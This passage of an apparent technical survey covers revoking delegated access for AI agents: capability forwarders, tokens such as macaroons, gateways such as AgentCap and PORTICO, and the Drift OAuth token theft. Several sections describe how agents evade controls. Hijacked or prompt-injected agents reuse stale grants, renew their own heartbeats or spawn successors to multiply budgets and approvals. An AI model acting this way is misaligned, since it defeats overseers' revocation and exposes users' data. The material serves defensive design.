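An agent's memory can also lose the source of a claim. Zhan, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, tested 49 combinations of memory system and model. In 48 of them, the stored memory kept a claim but lost the source's limits on how it could be used. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that storing an authority label with each memory eliminated the resulting unauthorized actions.

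Lost grant provenance is harder to notice because the summary can still be accurate. "M and W may export until 17:00" is true at 11:00 whether or not W has a direct grant from O, so checking it against current permissions will reveal no mistake. Preserving the sentence word for word won't help at 13:00. A label that names only one source for W's permission would fail in the same way if W has two.

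An agent that may have to work out the effect of a revocation therefore needs a record of every direct grant, with its issuer, recipient, scope and dates. It is safer to keep these records where the agent can't rewrite them and to request a new decision for each action. But the records must include every grant, and Choi and colleagues point out that OAuth's token exchange standard doesn't require a lasting link between the original token and the new one. If M exchanges its token for one that W can use, the effect of revoking M's token on W's depends on the implementation. And if several workers share one account, a service that identifies them only by that account can't determine whose grant O has revoked.

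## Capabilities that can be switched off by their grantor

Some systems keep no record of who holds a right. A *capability* is an unforgeable reference that lets whoever holds it use the resource it names, much as a key opens a door. If O gives M a capability for the sales data, M can pass a copy to W without telling anyone, and the storage service has no list from which O could delete M or W.

Redell (1974), in *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems*, considers ways O might take such a right back. Sending M a weaker replacement fails because M can keep the original. O could search M's memory and weaken every copy, but M might move copies during the search or have already given some to programs outside O's control. O could forbid copying, but then M couldn't pass the capability to another program as an argument. The more promising methods leave M's capability unchanged and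 alter what it leads to.

### The revocable forwarder

O can give M a reference to a small program that passes requests on, and keep the switch that disables it:

```
make_forwarder(target):
    enabled = true

    forward(request):
        if enabled: return target(request)
        else:       refuse

    disable():
        enabled = false

    return forward, disable
```

Redell called such a program a *caretaker*. Each call to `make_forwarder` creates a new one with its own switch. The export example then runs as follows:

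```
09:00  O:  m_ref, stop_m = make_forwarder(store)    O gives m_ref to M
09:30  M:  w_ref, stop_w = make_forwarder(m_ref)    M gives w_ref to W
11:00  W:  w_ref(export) -> m_ref -> store          allow
12:00  O:  stop_m()
13:00  W:  w_ref(export) -> m_ref                   refuse
```

At 13:00, W still has its reference, and M's forwarder for W is still on, but the path now ends at the forwarder that O has disabled. If O had also given W a separate forwarder to the store, W could keep exporting through it. W would have to choose the right reference itself, whereas a service that receives a set of signed credentials can search them for a valid chain.

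Revocation here doesn't require calculating a cascade. Each forwarder represents one grant, so together the forwarders store the same record of direct grants that Choi and colleagues proved a system needs.

M could have given W a copy of `m_ref`. O's switch would still stop both agents, but M couldn't stop W without O's help. Redell wanted everyone who passes on a right to be able to withdraw it. In one of his designs, the capabilities pass through a chain of small storage objects called links, and a request gets only the privileges that every link allows. Anyone who passes on a right can therefore reduce or end the access of everyone further along the chain.

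These chains have drawbacks. A caretaker adds a program call to every access, and links add many small objects for the system to store and follow. O also can't reuse an old link for another resource, because M still has a reference to the link and would gain access to the new resource. According to *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003), the capability operating systems KeyKOS and EROS reduced the delay of following a chain by caching where it led.

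### Requests that slip through

A forwarder can also fail if it checks its switch and forwards the request in separate steps. Stefan and Mitchell, in *Analysing Object-Capability Patterns With Murϕ*, examined a version that stores the switch in a separate object. They used Murϕ, a program that explores every state a small model can reach, and it found this sequence:

1. W sends a request to the forwarder.
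2. The forwarder asks whether the switch is on and receives the answer "yes".
3. O turns the switch off and receives confirmation.
4. The forwarder, relying on the earlier answer, sends the request to the store.

An earlier study had found the same fault. It did not occur when the model allowed only one message at a time, but Stefan and Mitchell reproduced it with three communicating processes in the programming language E. Their repair puts the switch and the final forwarding step in the same object, so the switch cannot change between the check and the forwarding. Murϕ explored 13,720,000 states of the repaired version without finding a violation.

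W may still be able to delay O's instruction to disable the forwarder, perhaps by flooding the network. Stefan and Mitchell suggest that O could prevent this by doing the final forwarding itself, since the instruction would not have to cross the network, but O would then have to be available for every export.

### Membranes

A plain forwarder controls requests to the store but not references that come back from it. If M asks for the March figures and the store replies with a direct reference to the data, M can still use that reference after O disables the forwarder at noon. Miller and Shapiro acknowledge in *Paradigm Regained* that their simple caretaker is safe only if the target never gives its clients direct access to itself.

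A *membrane* closes this gap by wrapping every capability that passes through it in either direction. The reference to the March figures reaches M as another forwarder, controlled by the same switch as the first. The membrane also wraps the references that M sends to the store, because otherwise the store could use a reference to one of M's own programs to send back an unwrapped capability.

A membrane works only if the system can tell capabilities from ordinary data. Stefan and Mitchell found no violation of the membrane's rule in their model, where this distinction is built in. They point out that Tahoe-LAFS, a distributed file system, cannot make the distinction because its capabilities are strings of characters. A user with full access to a directory can therefore put a capability in an ordinary file, where a user with read-only access can find it. A membrane would likewise miss an access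 token that the storage service included in the text of a report. It also cannot recover the figures M has already read.

### Derivation trees

The operating-system kernel seL4 can delete the capabilities themselves. It keeps them in its own protected memory, where programs refer to them by position and can't copy them without the kernel's help. A derivation tree records which capability each one came from. When O revokes a capability, the kernel deletes all of its descendants, whichever programs hold them. Because the kernel made every copy, it can find them all without the search through moving copies that failed for O earlier.

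To revoke M's access without also revoking W's, O has to set up separate branches in advance. If M and W both hold direct descendants of O's original capability, revoking the original removes both. For access to a service, O can create a separately numbered capability for each grant, keep it, and give out copies. Revoking the numbered capability for M then deletes M's copy and any copies M made for W, but leaves W's direct grant in place. M can't revoke W's copy in the same way, because seL4 normally places a copy of a copy beside the first copy in the tree, not below it. The kernel also controls only the capabilities on its own machine.

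A contributor to *Access control use cases*, an online discussion of capability systems, questions whether people usually want such a cascade. The contributor argues that a company firing an employee normally wants to remove that person's access without removing everything the person delegated. A forwarder fits this case badly because disabling M's forwarder interrupts W's legitimate work, while M keeps any capabilities it received from Karl. O would have to give W a new path before disabling the old one, and Karl would have to act separately.

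The same contributor describes a drawback of making every transfer revocable. OKL4, another kernel, removed the operation that gave a capability away outright and kept only one that the giver could reverse, so a trusted part of each application had to perform every transfer.

### Epochs and leases

An object's owner can also invalidate many capabilities at once without finding them. In a method Redell describes, the owner changes the object's identifier, which makes every existing capability for it useless, and receives a new capability with the new identifier. An *epoch* does the same with a counter. Each grant carries the counter's value when it was issued, and the service accepts the grant only if that value is still current.

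Suppose O's grant to M and M's delegation to W both carry epoch 4. When O advances the counter to 5, the service refuses both, along with any earlier grant from O directly to W, and O must issue new grants to everyone who should keep access. This suits an emergency in which O doesn't know which copies have leaked. For ordinary revocations, O could keep a separate counter for each agent to which it grants the right directly. W's delegation from M would carry the value of M's counter, while its direct grant from O would carry the value of W's own. The service stores one number per counter however many copies exist, but it must keep the latest value through a restart, or old grants will work again.

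A *lease* is a grant that expires unless the holder and the grantor keep renewing it. Gray and Cheriton introduced leases in 1989 for computers that keep temporary copies of files from a shared server. Before changing a file, the server gets approval from every computer with a current lease on it, or waits for the leases to expire. If a computer crashes, the server has to wait only until that computer's lease expires.

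In the forwarder, O could replace `enabled` with a time limit:

```
forward(request):
    if now < valid_until: return target(request)
    else:                 refuse

renew(minutes):
    valid_until = now + minutes
```

If O last renews the forwarder at 11:55 for ten minutes, the forwarder stops working at 12:05, much as a short-lived credential would. O can also keep the switch and use it to stop M at noon, if O's message gets through. Under Gray and Cheriton's leases, by contrast, the server may not act without the holder's consent before the term ends, so M would have until 12:05 unless it agreed to stop sooner.

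### Whether capabilities can be revoked

Despite these mechanisms, critics have long objected that capability systems cannot support revocation. Miller, Yee and Shapiro quote a 2001 paper by Chander, Dean and Mitchell, which calls delegation in such systems trivial and revocation "infeasible". The argument is that once a program has a capability, nobody else can remove it, and having it is enough for access.

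Miller and colleagues accept that O can't remove the capability from M, but argue that O can still end M's access by giving M a forwarder and later disabling it. This also cuts off anyone M has passed the reference to, since M never had direct access to give away. They note that Redell described the method in 1974, almost thirty years earlier.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as access. Miller and Shapiro distinguish *permission*, which is what a program may use directly, from *authority*, which includes the effects it can cause through other programs. M's only permission is to use the forwarder. After noon, M keeps that permission but loses its authority over the sales data. Judged by permissions alone, O has revoked nothing.

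This makes it harder to find out who has access. Miller and Shapiro discuss a proposal to give security officers a list of everyone with permission to use a compromised object. M and W would be missing from the list for the sales data, because both reach it through forwarders. To find them, an officer would have to know what the forwarders do and who can call them.

Miller and colleagues also concede that the objection is correct for what they call "capabilities as keys". In that model, anyone may copy a key and give it to anyone else. Keys are also separate from the programs that use them, so no one can build a forwarder out of keys. Their real-world example is SPKI, whose signed certificates work much like the credentials in the export example. They say nothing strictly prevents building a forwarder for SPKI certificates, but they had not heard of anyone doing so and were unsure whether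 it would be practical.

In a mailing-list message that borrows the paper's title, *Capability Myths Demolished*, Gutmann (2015) objected that carefully chosen examples and theoretical solutions can "demolish" any myth, even if the solutions don't work in practice. This is too dismissive of the forwarder, since working systems had used it, but it is a fair warning about the conditions the reply depends on. O must set up the forwarder before granting access, every path from M to the data must go through it, and O's instruction must reach it. If O gave M a direct reference at 09:00, creating a forwarder at noon would not let O revoke that reference.

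The reply therefore holds where every use passes through something the grantor controls. A storage service that accepts signed credentials from anywhere doesn't meet this condition, but O can create it by putting a gateway in front. In his exchange with Miller in *Comparing capability systems* (2026), Karp remarks that caretakers are an option for any capability system. The service would accept requests only from the gateway, and M's and W's credentials would be valid only there, so the gateway would have to be running whenever anyone exports.

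### Tokens that holders can narrow

Several token formats let a holder restrict a token before passing it on, without contacting the issuer. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced one such format for cloud services. A macaroon carries a list of restrictions, called *caveats*, which can limit who may use it, how, and in what context.

Macaroons rely on HMAC, a function that combines a key and a message into a short code. Without the key, nobody can feasibly compute the code for a new message, and the code doesn't reveal the key. The storage service has a secret key K and computes the first code from the macaroon's identifier. Each caveat then produces a new code, with the previous code as its key:

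s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)
s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "before 17:00")
s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "March figures only")

The service gives O the identifier and s₀. O adds the time limit and gives M the identifier, the caveat and s₁, but not s₀. M adds the limit to March and gives W the identifier, both caveats and s₂. To remove the limit to March, W would need s₁, which it can't work out from s₂. W can add further caveats, using s₂ as the next key. When W sends a request, the service recomputes the codes from K and allows the request only if the last code matches the one W sent and every caveat holds.

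If A(T) is the set of requests that token T allows, adding caveat c gives

A(T + c) = A(T) ∩ {requests that satisfy c}

which can't be larger than A(T). Madden (2024), in slides on using macaroons with OAuth, gives expiry as an example. If holders have added several expiry times, the earliest one applies.

None of this revokes a macaroon that M already holds. At noon, O could add "before 12:00" to a copy of it, but M would keep presenting the one it has.

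Biscuit and UCAN, two later formats, use public-key signatures, so services can check tokens without holding a secret like K, which would also let them create new ones.

A Biscuit token consists of signed blocks. Whoever holds the token can append a block of checks, written in a small logic language, and the service accepts a request only if every check passes. By default, the service ignores facts stated in appended blocks when it evaluates earlier checks, so the holder can't satisfy an earlier check by appending the facts it requires. In UCAN, each delegator signs a separate statement with its own key. The service checks that the statements form a chain and that the request meets the conditions in every one, as in SPKI.

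The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes CAPMAS, a system for agents that selects permissions by comparing their meaning with the task and then issues macaroons for them. The selection may be wrong, but later holders of the macaroons can't widen it.

### How each format handles revocation

All three formats need something extra for revocation:

| Format | What O can revoke | Effect on W |
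|---|---|---|
| Macaroon | the identifier, if the service keeps a list of revoked ones | W loses every token made from the same original, including one directly from O |
| Macaroon with a third-party caveat | M's grant, by no longer confirming it | W loses only tokens that carry this caveat |
| Biscuit | the block that O added for M, by its revocation identifier | W loses only tokens that contain this block |
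| UCAN | O's delegation to M, in a signed record that names it by its hash | W loses only chains that include this delegation |

A third-party caveat makes a macaroon valid only together with a second macaroon, called a *discharge*, from a named server. When O narrows the macaroon for M, it could add a caveat requiring a discharge from its own server, and have the server issue discharges that last ten minutes. When the server stops issuing them at noon, M and W lose access by 12:10, because W's macaroon inherited the caveat and W can't remove it. A direct grant from O to W wouldn't carry the caveat and would keep working. This is the regular confirmation that Li and Feigenbaum recommended, with the holder collecting it.

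Biscuit and UCAN revoke a single grant more precisely than a list of macaroon identifiers does, and neither requires O to know that W exists. Any token that W made from M's token contains O's block or depends on O's delegation, so revoking O's grant invalidates it too. As with status lists, the revocation takes effect only after the identifier or signed record reaches the service.

### Checking every link before a tool call

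*AgentCap* combines narrowing with a gateway for agents. An agent must ask a policy engine for a token before each tool call, and the gateway checks the token before passing the call to the tool. When one agent delegates to another, the action and resource must stay the same, and the call budget and lifetime cannot increase. The number of further delegations allowed must fall, which limits the length of every chain.

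If W presents a delegated token, the gateway starts with W's delegation and works back towards the root. At each step it checks the delegator's signature, checks that the new token is no broader than its parent was at the time of delegation, and looks for a revocation. Finally it checks the policy engine's signature on the original token. The gateway repeats these checks on every call, so revoking M's token also stops W's next call. As with a forwarder, this works because agents can reach the tools only through the gateway.

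Revocation can also be automatic. Each agent begins with a trust score of 0.8, which falls by 30 percent whenever the gate refuses a request or the surrounding system reports abnormal behaviour. Three such events in a row reduce it to 0.560, then 0.392, then 0.274. With the default settings, the agent loses its permission to write data after the second event and all its permissions after the third. Refusals caused by honest mistakes also count, so a confused agent could lose access as quickly as a malicious one.

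Over 10,000 repetitions, verifying a token took a median of 79.9 microseconds and verifying a three-level delegation chain took 151.4. In small scripted tests, the system rejected all nine attempts to expand delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. A larger test used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks that can include hostile text meant to redirect an agent. The share of successful attacks fell from 45.63 to 5.09 percent with GPT-4o and from 33.23 percent to zero with GPT-5.4. Each AgentDojo figure comes from a single run. On tasks without an attack, the completion rate fell by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4.

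The AgentDojo results cover hijacked agents but not withdrawn grants. *AgentCap*'s software tests include revocation, but its evaluation doesn't report how long a revocation takes to reach the gateway or what happens to calls already in progress. Its design also assumes one trusted policy engine and gateway. Secure delegation between agents and tool servers under separate administrators is left to future work, so the design doesn't yet cover cases where O, M and W belong to different companies.

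## Agents that accumulate grants over long tasks

In the export example, O can identify the grant to revoke. But an agent that works for days may collect dozens of grants from several people, and often nobody keeps a list. To revoke one of these grants, someone must first know that it exists and notice that the agent no longer needs it.

### How the grants add up

Suppose M's job grows from exporting sales figures to writing to customers about late orders. By noon it has received four grants:

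| Grant | When M needs it | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Export the sales data | 09:00 to 17:00 | 17:00 |
| Read customers' addresses, to correct one report | 10:00 to 10:10 | 17:00 |
| Send email from Ines's account | 11:00 to 11:05 | when somebody disconnects M |
| Use a token that two other programs share | 11:30 to 11:40 | when somebody replaces the token |

O widened M's access for one ten-minute step and never narrowed it afterward. The email grant is a *connector*, a link to another service that a user approves once. Under OAuth, the email service typically gives M a short-lived access token and a longer-lived *refresh token*, which M can exchange for new access tokens without asking Ines again. M can therefore keep its access after each access token expires.

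An agent that works through a user's account may also inherit permissions that the user needed for an earlier job. *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?*, an opinion article in Help Net Security from the compliance-software company Sprinto, points out that when a retiring agent shares a token with programs that are still running, nobody can say which permissions belong to the agent and which to the programs. Revoking the token would stop those programs too.

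Grants that are harmless separately may be dangerous together. From 11:00 M can read customers' addresses and email them to anyone, although nobody decided to allow this. Delegation can also multiply a limit. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user authorizes the purchase of one item, and the agent passes the task to two purchasing agents that may each buy one, so together they can buy two without either exceeding its own limit. To prevent this, each purchasing agent would have to reserve the item in a shared record before buying it.

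Employees usually lose access when they leave or change jobs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists many more reasons to revoke an agent's access, including the end of a task, the removal of a tool, a new prompt or model, corrupted memory and an unusual pattern of calls. Several of these can occur within one working day.

### What companies report

In 2026, Delinea, which sells identity-security software, surveyed IT and security leaders about AI tools and agents. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done*, 42 percent said their organizations had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended. Some organizations revoked permissions on a schedule, some waited for an audit, and others relied on employees to disconnect the tools. Only 36 percent of IT respondents could always trace an AI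 tool's access to sensitive data back to the person who authorized it.

These figures are weak evidence of how common the problem is. Delinea sells products that address it, and the article gives neither the sample size nor the wording of the questions. The respondents also reported what they believed about their own systems. Almost all of them (99.7 percent) said they had a formal policy on AI access to data, which suggests that the sample was unusually well prepared or that respondents interpreted the question loosely. The survey doesn't show how many grants outlast their purpose or for how long. Researchers could get better evidence from services' logs by comparing the permissions agents hold with those they still use.

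### The theft of Drift's tokens

Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that let Drift use those companies' accounts at other services, including Salesforce, which stores sales and customer records. In August 2025, attackers used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from hundreds of companies.

ThaiCERT's *Data Leak in Salesloft Drift Traced to GitHub Breach* (2025) summarizes the investigation by Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google. The attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June. They then entered Drift's cloud environment and stole its customers' tokens. BTW Media's *Salesforce's Drift token campaign made OAuth consent an accountability boundary* dates the thefts from Salesforce accounts from 8 August to at least 18 August. The tokens were valid, so the attackers didn't need a flaw in Salesforce's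 core platform.

Several companies then had to cut off access:

- On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce, as BeyondMachines' *Massive data breach compromises over 700 organizations* (2025) reports. Salesforce also removed Drift from its app marketplace.
- On 28 August, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's account of the attack, added that the thieves had also taken tokens for Drift's email integration. They advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.
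- Google revoked the affected email tokens and disabled Drift's connection to Google Workspace, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Security Orgs Now Publicizing Impact Beyond Salesloft-Salesforce Integrations*.
- By 3 September, Salesloft had announced that it would take Drift offline. In its own statement, Salesloft says that during the shutdown it replaced customers' OAuth tokens, employees' passwords and other secrets, and shortened sessions on its internal systems.

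The first revocation came 12 days after the earliest known theft and covered only one of the services Drift could use. Google announced the theft of the email tokens eight days later. Salesforce and Google could each revoke only the tokens they had issued, so the responders had to find every service Drift was connected to. Customers who wanted to use Drift with Salesforce again had to disconnect it and reconnect with valid credentials, which amounts to making a new grant.

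Revoking Drift's tokens also left other stolen credentials working, because each was a separate grant from a separate issuer. Daily Security Review's *Salesloft Breach Exposes OAuth Tokens Used in Salesforce Data-Theft Campaign* quotes Salesloft's early finding that the attackers mainly wanted credentials, such as passwords and cloud access keys, that customers had stored in their Salesforce records.

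### Ending a grant when its subtask ends

O's grant of access to the addresses should have ended at 10:10, when M finished correcting the report. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) is named for temporary access that remains available after the reason for it has gone. The paper's system, PORTICO, sits between a coding agent and its tools and tries to end each grant on time.

PORTICO takes its instructions from a *task contract*, which the agent can't change. The contract specifies what the agent may use from the start, which further grants it may request, which events end those grants, and what is always forbidden. The agent gains and uses additional access in three steps:

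1. *Request.* The agent asks for a particular resource and effect, such as writing to a file. PORTICO looks for a matching rule in the contract. The request can select an existing rule but can't create one.
2. *Grant.* If a rule matches, PORTICO issues *handles*, which are references that each stand for one resource and the permitted effects on it. They appear among the agent's available tools at its next step.
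3. *Invoke.* The agent uses a handle, and PORTICO checks that the grant is still open before it runs the tool.

Each handle is tied to the epoch in which PORTICO issued it. When the grant closes, PORTICO removes its handles from the agent's list of tools and rejects any later attempt to use them. An action goes ahead only if

no general prohibition applies ∧ the task is in the right phase ∧ (the contract allowed the action from the start ∨ an open grant covers it)

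An agent that remembers an old handle therefore gains nothing from it, because PORTICO's own records determine whether the grant is open.

The contract can close a grant when a test passes, a subtask ends or the task enters a new phase. PORTICO accepts reports of these events only from trusted sources, such as a test it launched itself or the software that manages the workflow. An authenticated person can also revoke a grant. If the agent writes that it has finished, or that it needs more time, PORTICO records the text but neither closes nor extends the grant. Otherwise an agent under an attacker's control could keep its access by never declaring the work complete. The agent also cannot reopen a closed grant just by asking again. Reopening requires a new trusted event, such as human approval or the start of another phase.

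### The timeout task

In Santos-Grueiro's running example, an agent has to pass an optional timeout setting from `src/api.py` to `src/serialization.py`. Under the contract, the agent has access to the first file and the related tests from the start. It may request the second file when it needs it, but it may not access the project's packaging notes.

| Agent's action or event | PORTICO's response |
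|---|---|
| The task starts | Provides `src/api.py`, its test file and the test command |
| The agent tries to read `notes/packaging.md` | Refuses |
| The agent requests `src/serialization.py` | Grants access and issues handles for the next step |
| The agent reads and edits the file | Allows both |
| The tests pass | Closes the grant and removes the handles |
| The agent tries an old handle again | Refuses |
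| The agent tries the packaging notes again | Refuses |

A fixed list of permitted files would either omit the serialization file, which the agent needs, or keep it available for the whole task. Reading the notes requires the same tool as reading the serialization file, so a system that only switches whole tools on and off couldn't allow one and refuse the other.

### What revocation changed in the tests

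Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same grants at the same moments but never closed them. In ten runs, both versions completed the task and made the same decisions until PORTICO closed the grant. When the agent then tried to reread a file under the old grant, PORTICO refused all ten attempts and the non-revoking version allowed all ten.

A second test used six fixed sequences in which an agent received permission to write, used it once and then tried to write again after closure. PORTICO carried out none of the six forbidden writes, while the non-revoking version carried out all six. The results were the same in two further sets of six cases, which included changes to version-control data and network traffic as well as file writes. In one of these sets, the language model Qwen3-Coder 30B chose the actions after receiving a malicious instruction to reuse its old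 access.

These results show that the mechanism works, but a different outcome was unlikely because the comparison system had no rule for closing a grant. They don't show how often an agent would misuse leftover access on its own. In a small check with three newer models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8, neither system recorded a violation.

The effect on completed work is more informative. One set of 37 tasks, with five runs each, often required access beyond the starting permissions:

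| System | Runs completed | Share of runs within scope |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of permissions | 180 of 185 | 92% |
| PORTICO without further grants | about 21% | 100% |
| PORTICO with temporary grants | 161 of 185 | 100% |

Temporary grants recovered most of the work that the narrow starting permissions had blocked. But in additional tests on real Python projects, PORTICO completed 31 of 42 cases, while a version that kept grants open for the whole task completed all 42. Some contracts closed a grant too early or provided no way to renew it, and some models didn't request a new one. For example, an agent may pass its tests, lose access to a file and then discover that the file needs another change.

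Hiding closed grants from the agent had no consistent effect on how often it attempted forbidden actions. In one group of tests, PORTICO blocked 67 forbidden attempts, compared with 84 for the system that let the agent see a wide range of options. In another group, PORTICO blocked 48 and the other system blocked 39. No forbidden action took effect in either group, because both systems checked the handle when the agent tried to use it.

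### What PORTICO depends on

Every tool call has to pass through PORTICO, and PORTICO's catalogue of tools must correctly describe what each call can do. Shell commands are hard to describe because one line can read a file, change another and contact a server. PORTICO refuses commands it can't classify or requires explicit approval for them.

PORTICO also relies on the contract being right, and it grants too much if the contract does. In the main tests, the same contract both controlled the agent and defined a violation, so a perfect score shows only that PORTICO followed the contract. Santos-Grueiro judged the attempts made after closure against separate answer files that PORTICO didn't read. The main test on real projects showed no difference in safety, because all six systems, including one with full access, completed all 14 tasks without a forbidden action.

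The tested version of PORTICO handled one request at a time. If several ran at once, a grant could close after PORTICO had approved an action but before the action took effect. A forwarder that checks its switch too early has the same problem. Santos-Grueiro says a concurrent version would have to check the handle again immediately before the action takes effect.

### Other events that can end access

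PORTICO relies on someone knowing in advance which event marks the end of a subtask. Other designs use different events. *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) gives an agent a single-use token, while *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) restricts what an agent may do after a security warning without cancelling its grant. Like a lease, a credential can also depend on a *heartbeat*, a regular signal that must keep arriving.

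| Design | What ends the access | How the agent can regain it |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat | a missed signal | a new renewal |
| PORTICO | the end of the subtask | a new request after a trusted event |
| Agent Control Protocol | use of the token | another successful request |
| Agent-ZTA | a relevant security event | recovery, if the policy allows it |

A heartbeat signal from O shows that O still supports the grant, but one from M shows only that M is still running, so a hijacked M could renew its own access indefinitely. Revocation delays can add up if M may renew W's credential past the expiry of M's own, as they can with a gateway that summarizes a chain.

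In Agent Control Protocol, an agent making a request proves its identity and presents a capability token. The protocol checks the request against current policy and the agent's recent behaviour. If it admits the request, it records the decision and issues a single-use execution token, which is shorter-lived than the capability token. A thief who copies a used execution token gains nothing, but the agent can keep requesting new ones, so revoking its authority means refusing its next request.

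Checking recent behaviour can stop a series of actions that look harmless individually. In a test with 500 valid requests, a system that checked each request separately approved all of them. Agent Control Protocol approved two automatically, then began escalating requests, and started refusing them after 11 actions. However, it counts each agent's actions separately, so when several agents made the same requests for a shared resource, each received two automatic approvals, or 2N for N agents. An agent that could create other agents with their own identities might therefore obtain more approvals for the same task.

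Agent-ZTA separates what an agent has received from what it may use now. For an agent's work on a particular branch of a task, the rule is

E = D ∩ C ∩ K

Here D is what the chain of delegation permits, C is what the branch's current security mode permits, and K is what the policy permits given the latest information about the agents in the chain. In normal mode, C excludes nothing. A restricted mode allows fewer operations, and a "jail" mode allows only those that are safe for a suspect branch under the policy, which may be none.

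In one of Khan and Syed's examples, the agent at the end of a chain is allowed to read and write a resource. A monitor then reports a problem with an agent higher up. The policy treats that agent as relevant to writing but not to reading, so the last agent loses write access but can still read, although its credentials haven't changed. A warning about one agent can also affect agents above it in the chain. If agent W reads a malicious document, the policy can restrict the work that M, an agent above W, does in reliance on W, without restricting M's other tasks.

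This is useful when a suspicion may turn out to be wrong, because O can restore W's access without issuing new credentials. E can never exceed D, so the restored access can't go beyond the original grant. But W's credentials remain valid, so a service that checks only signatures and dates would still accept them. Agent-ZTA also relies on other systems to detect problems. If a required report is missing or too old, the default is to refuse the request. Khan and Syed give worked examples but no measurements, so the harm from mistaken or late warnings is unknown.

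### Copies, successors and restored agents

M may also change while it works. Some agents edit their own code, try several modified versions and return to an older version when a change fails. In *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, Zhu and Wang (2026) ask what should happen to the original agent's authority.

In one example, an agent that may spend 100 units creates two successors. Each successor is acceptable by itself, but if both inherit the whole grant, they can spend 200 units between them. If one keeps the right to read sensitive data and the other keeps the right to send data outside the company, together they may be able to leak the data.

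Zhu and Wang keep the agents' authority in a ledger outside their control. Each version, or *generation*, has one parent and a sequence number that the ledger never reuses, even if two versions have identical code. Each also carries a set of marks that identifies its ancestors:

marks of g = marks of g's parent ∪ {g's own mark}

To revoke an ancestor, an administrator adds its mark to a permanent list. The ledger then rejects new actions from any generation that carries this mark, so nobody has to find the descendants. If a descendant was offline during the revocation, its next request fails.

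When an agent splits into several successors, they share what remains of its budget. If M has spent 30 of its 100 units, its successors might receive 40 and 30, but no more than 70 in total. The ledger retires M and activates them in a single transaction, so M can't spend anything once they can. In general,

units already spent + units remaining to active generations ≤ units originally granted

Restoring an old version doesn't restore its budget. Suppose an administrator saves a copy of M at 09:30, before M has spent anything, and restores it at 11:30, after M has spent 30 units. The restored program may contain a record of 100 units left. The ledger registers it as a new generation whose parent is the current generation, requires new approval, and gives it at most the remaining 70 units.

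The requirements are stricter for a restoration after a revocation. If O revokes M's line at noon, a copy restored at 13:00 has no valid generation to inherit from. The copy needs a new grant from an independent authority, and the ledger accepts one only if no other generation of the agent is active.

This protection fails if the administrator also restores the ledger from a backup made before noon, because the revocation would disappear from it. Zhu and Wang's proofs assume that the ledger never loses or reverses such records, includes every descendant and controls every protected action. Their core model also allows each generation only one parent, which excludes the difficult cases in the delegation graph, such as a program like W with one grant from M and another from O.

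The prototype gave the expected answer in all 32 registered cases through each of two interfaces. It also passed tests with crashes at 16 points and tests with 32 orderings of competing requests. Zhu and Wang then connected it to one agent version from each of two public systems, OurArk and the Darwin Gödel Machine, which modifies its own code. The prototype doesn't authenticate callers or verify public-key signatures, which a real deployment would need.

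*Agent Authenticator* (2026) keeps an agent's key in secure hardware and attaches a counter to the agent's requests so that a service can detect copies. If the counter does not increase between requests, the service treats the agent as cloned and revokes its credential. For example, if the service has already received 42 and a copy sends 41, both the copy and the original lose access. A copy on the same machine might be harder to detect, because it could use the same hardware, and the counter would then rise normally.

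### What the agent has already read

Closing a grant doesn't remove anything from an agent's memory. Santos-Grueiro states that after revocation, a file's name and whatever the agent read in the file may remain in the conversation. PORTICO stops the agent from opening the file again, but not from using the contents in work that its other permissions allow.

In this section's opening example, if O revoked the grant that gave M the customers' addresses at 10:10, M would still remember them and could send them out from Ines's account at 11:00. O would also have to restrict M's use of email, or restart M without that part of its memory. An agent's memory may also extend beyond its current conversation. Stored results and search databases can hold customer data too, according to Help Net Security's article on retiring agents.

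Zhou and Zhang distinguish several stages of control over data. Revocation can block future reads. Once the agent has stored the data, somebody has to control how the agent uses it and where it sends it. Nobody can recall data that a recipient already has. Their survey describes systems that track how data moves, including CaMeL, which records where each value came from and checks a policy before passing it to a tool. Such a system could refuse to email the addresses after 10:10 if its policy took the revocation into account.

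Credentials are an exception, because their issuers can invalidate them even after an agent or a thief has read them. If M found a database password in the sales records, revoking M's access to the records would leave the password valid, just as revoking Drift's tokens left the credentials in its customers' data valid. The database's owner would have to change the password.

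## Stopping work that was authorized before the revocation

At 11:59 W puts an export of the sales data in the storage provider's queue, to run at 12:30. The queue verifies W's credentials and accepts the job. O revokes M's grant at noon. Even if the revocation reaches every verifier within a second, the export may still run at 12:30, because nobody has to present a credential again.

W could leave several kinds of unfinished work behind:

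| What W leaves behind | Why it can still take effect after noon |
|---|---|
| A message in a queue | The queue checked W's credentials when it accepted the message |
| A scheduled job | The scheduler runs the job under its own account |
| A reservation | The provider has already agreed, and completing the operation requires only the reservation number |
| A derived credential | It has its own dates, and services may not connect it with M's grant |
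| An operation in progress | The service checked W's credentials only at the start |

Zhu and Wang call all of these *carriers* of authority. Revoking a single token deals with one carrier and may leave the others untouched.

### What a reply to a cancellation means

O could ask the provider to cancel the job. *The 2026-07-28 MCP Specification Release Candidate* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) announced that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) handles long-running work through an extension called Tasks. The server returns a task identifier instead of a result, and the client uses the identifier to check the task's status. MCP's *Tasks* requires a server to acknowledge a cancellation request with an empty reply, but the server "is not obligated to actually stop the work". The status may remain "working" after the acknowledgement, and it may change to "completed" if the work finishes before it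 is stopped.

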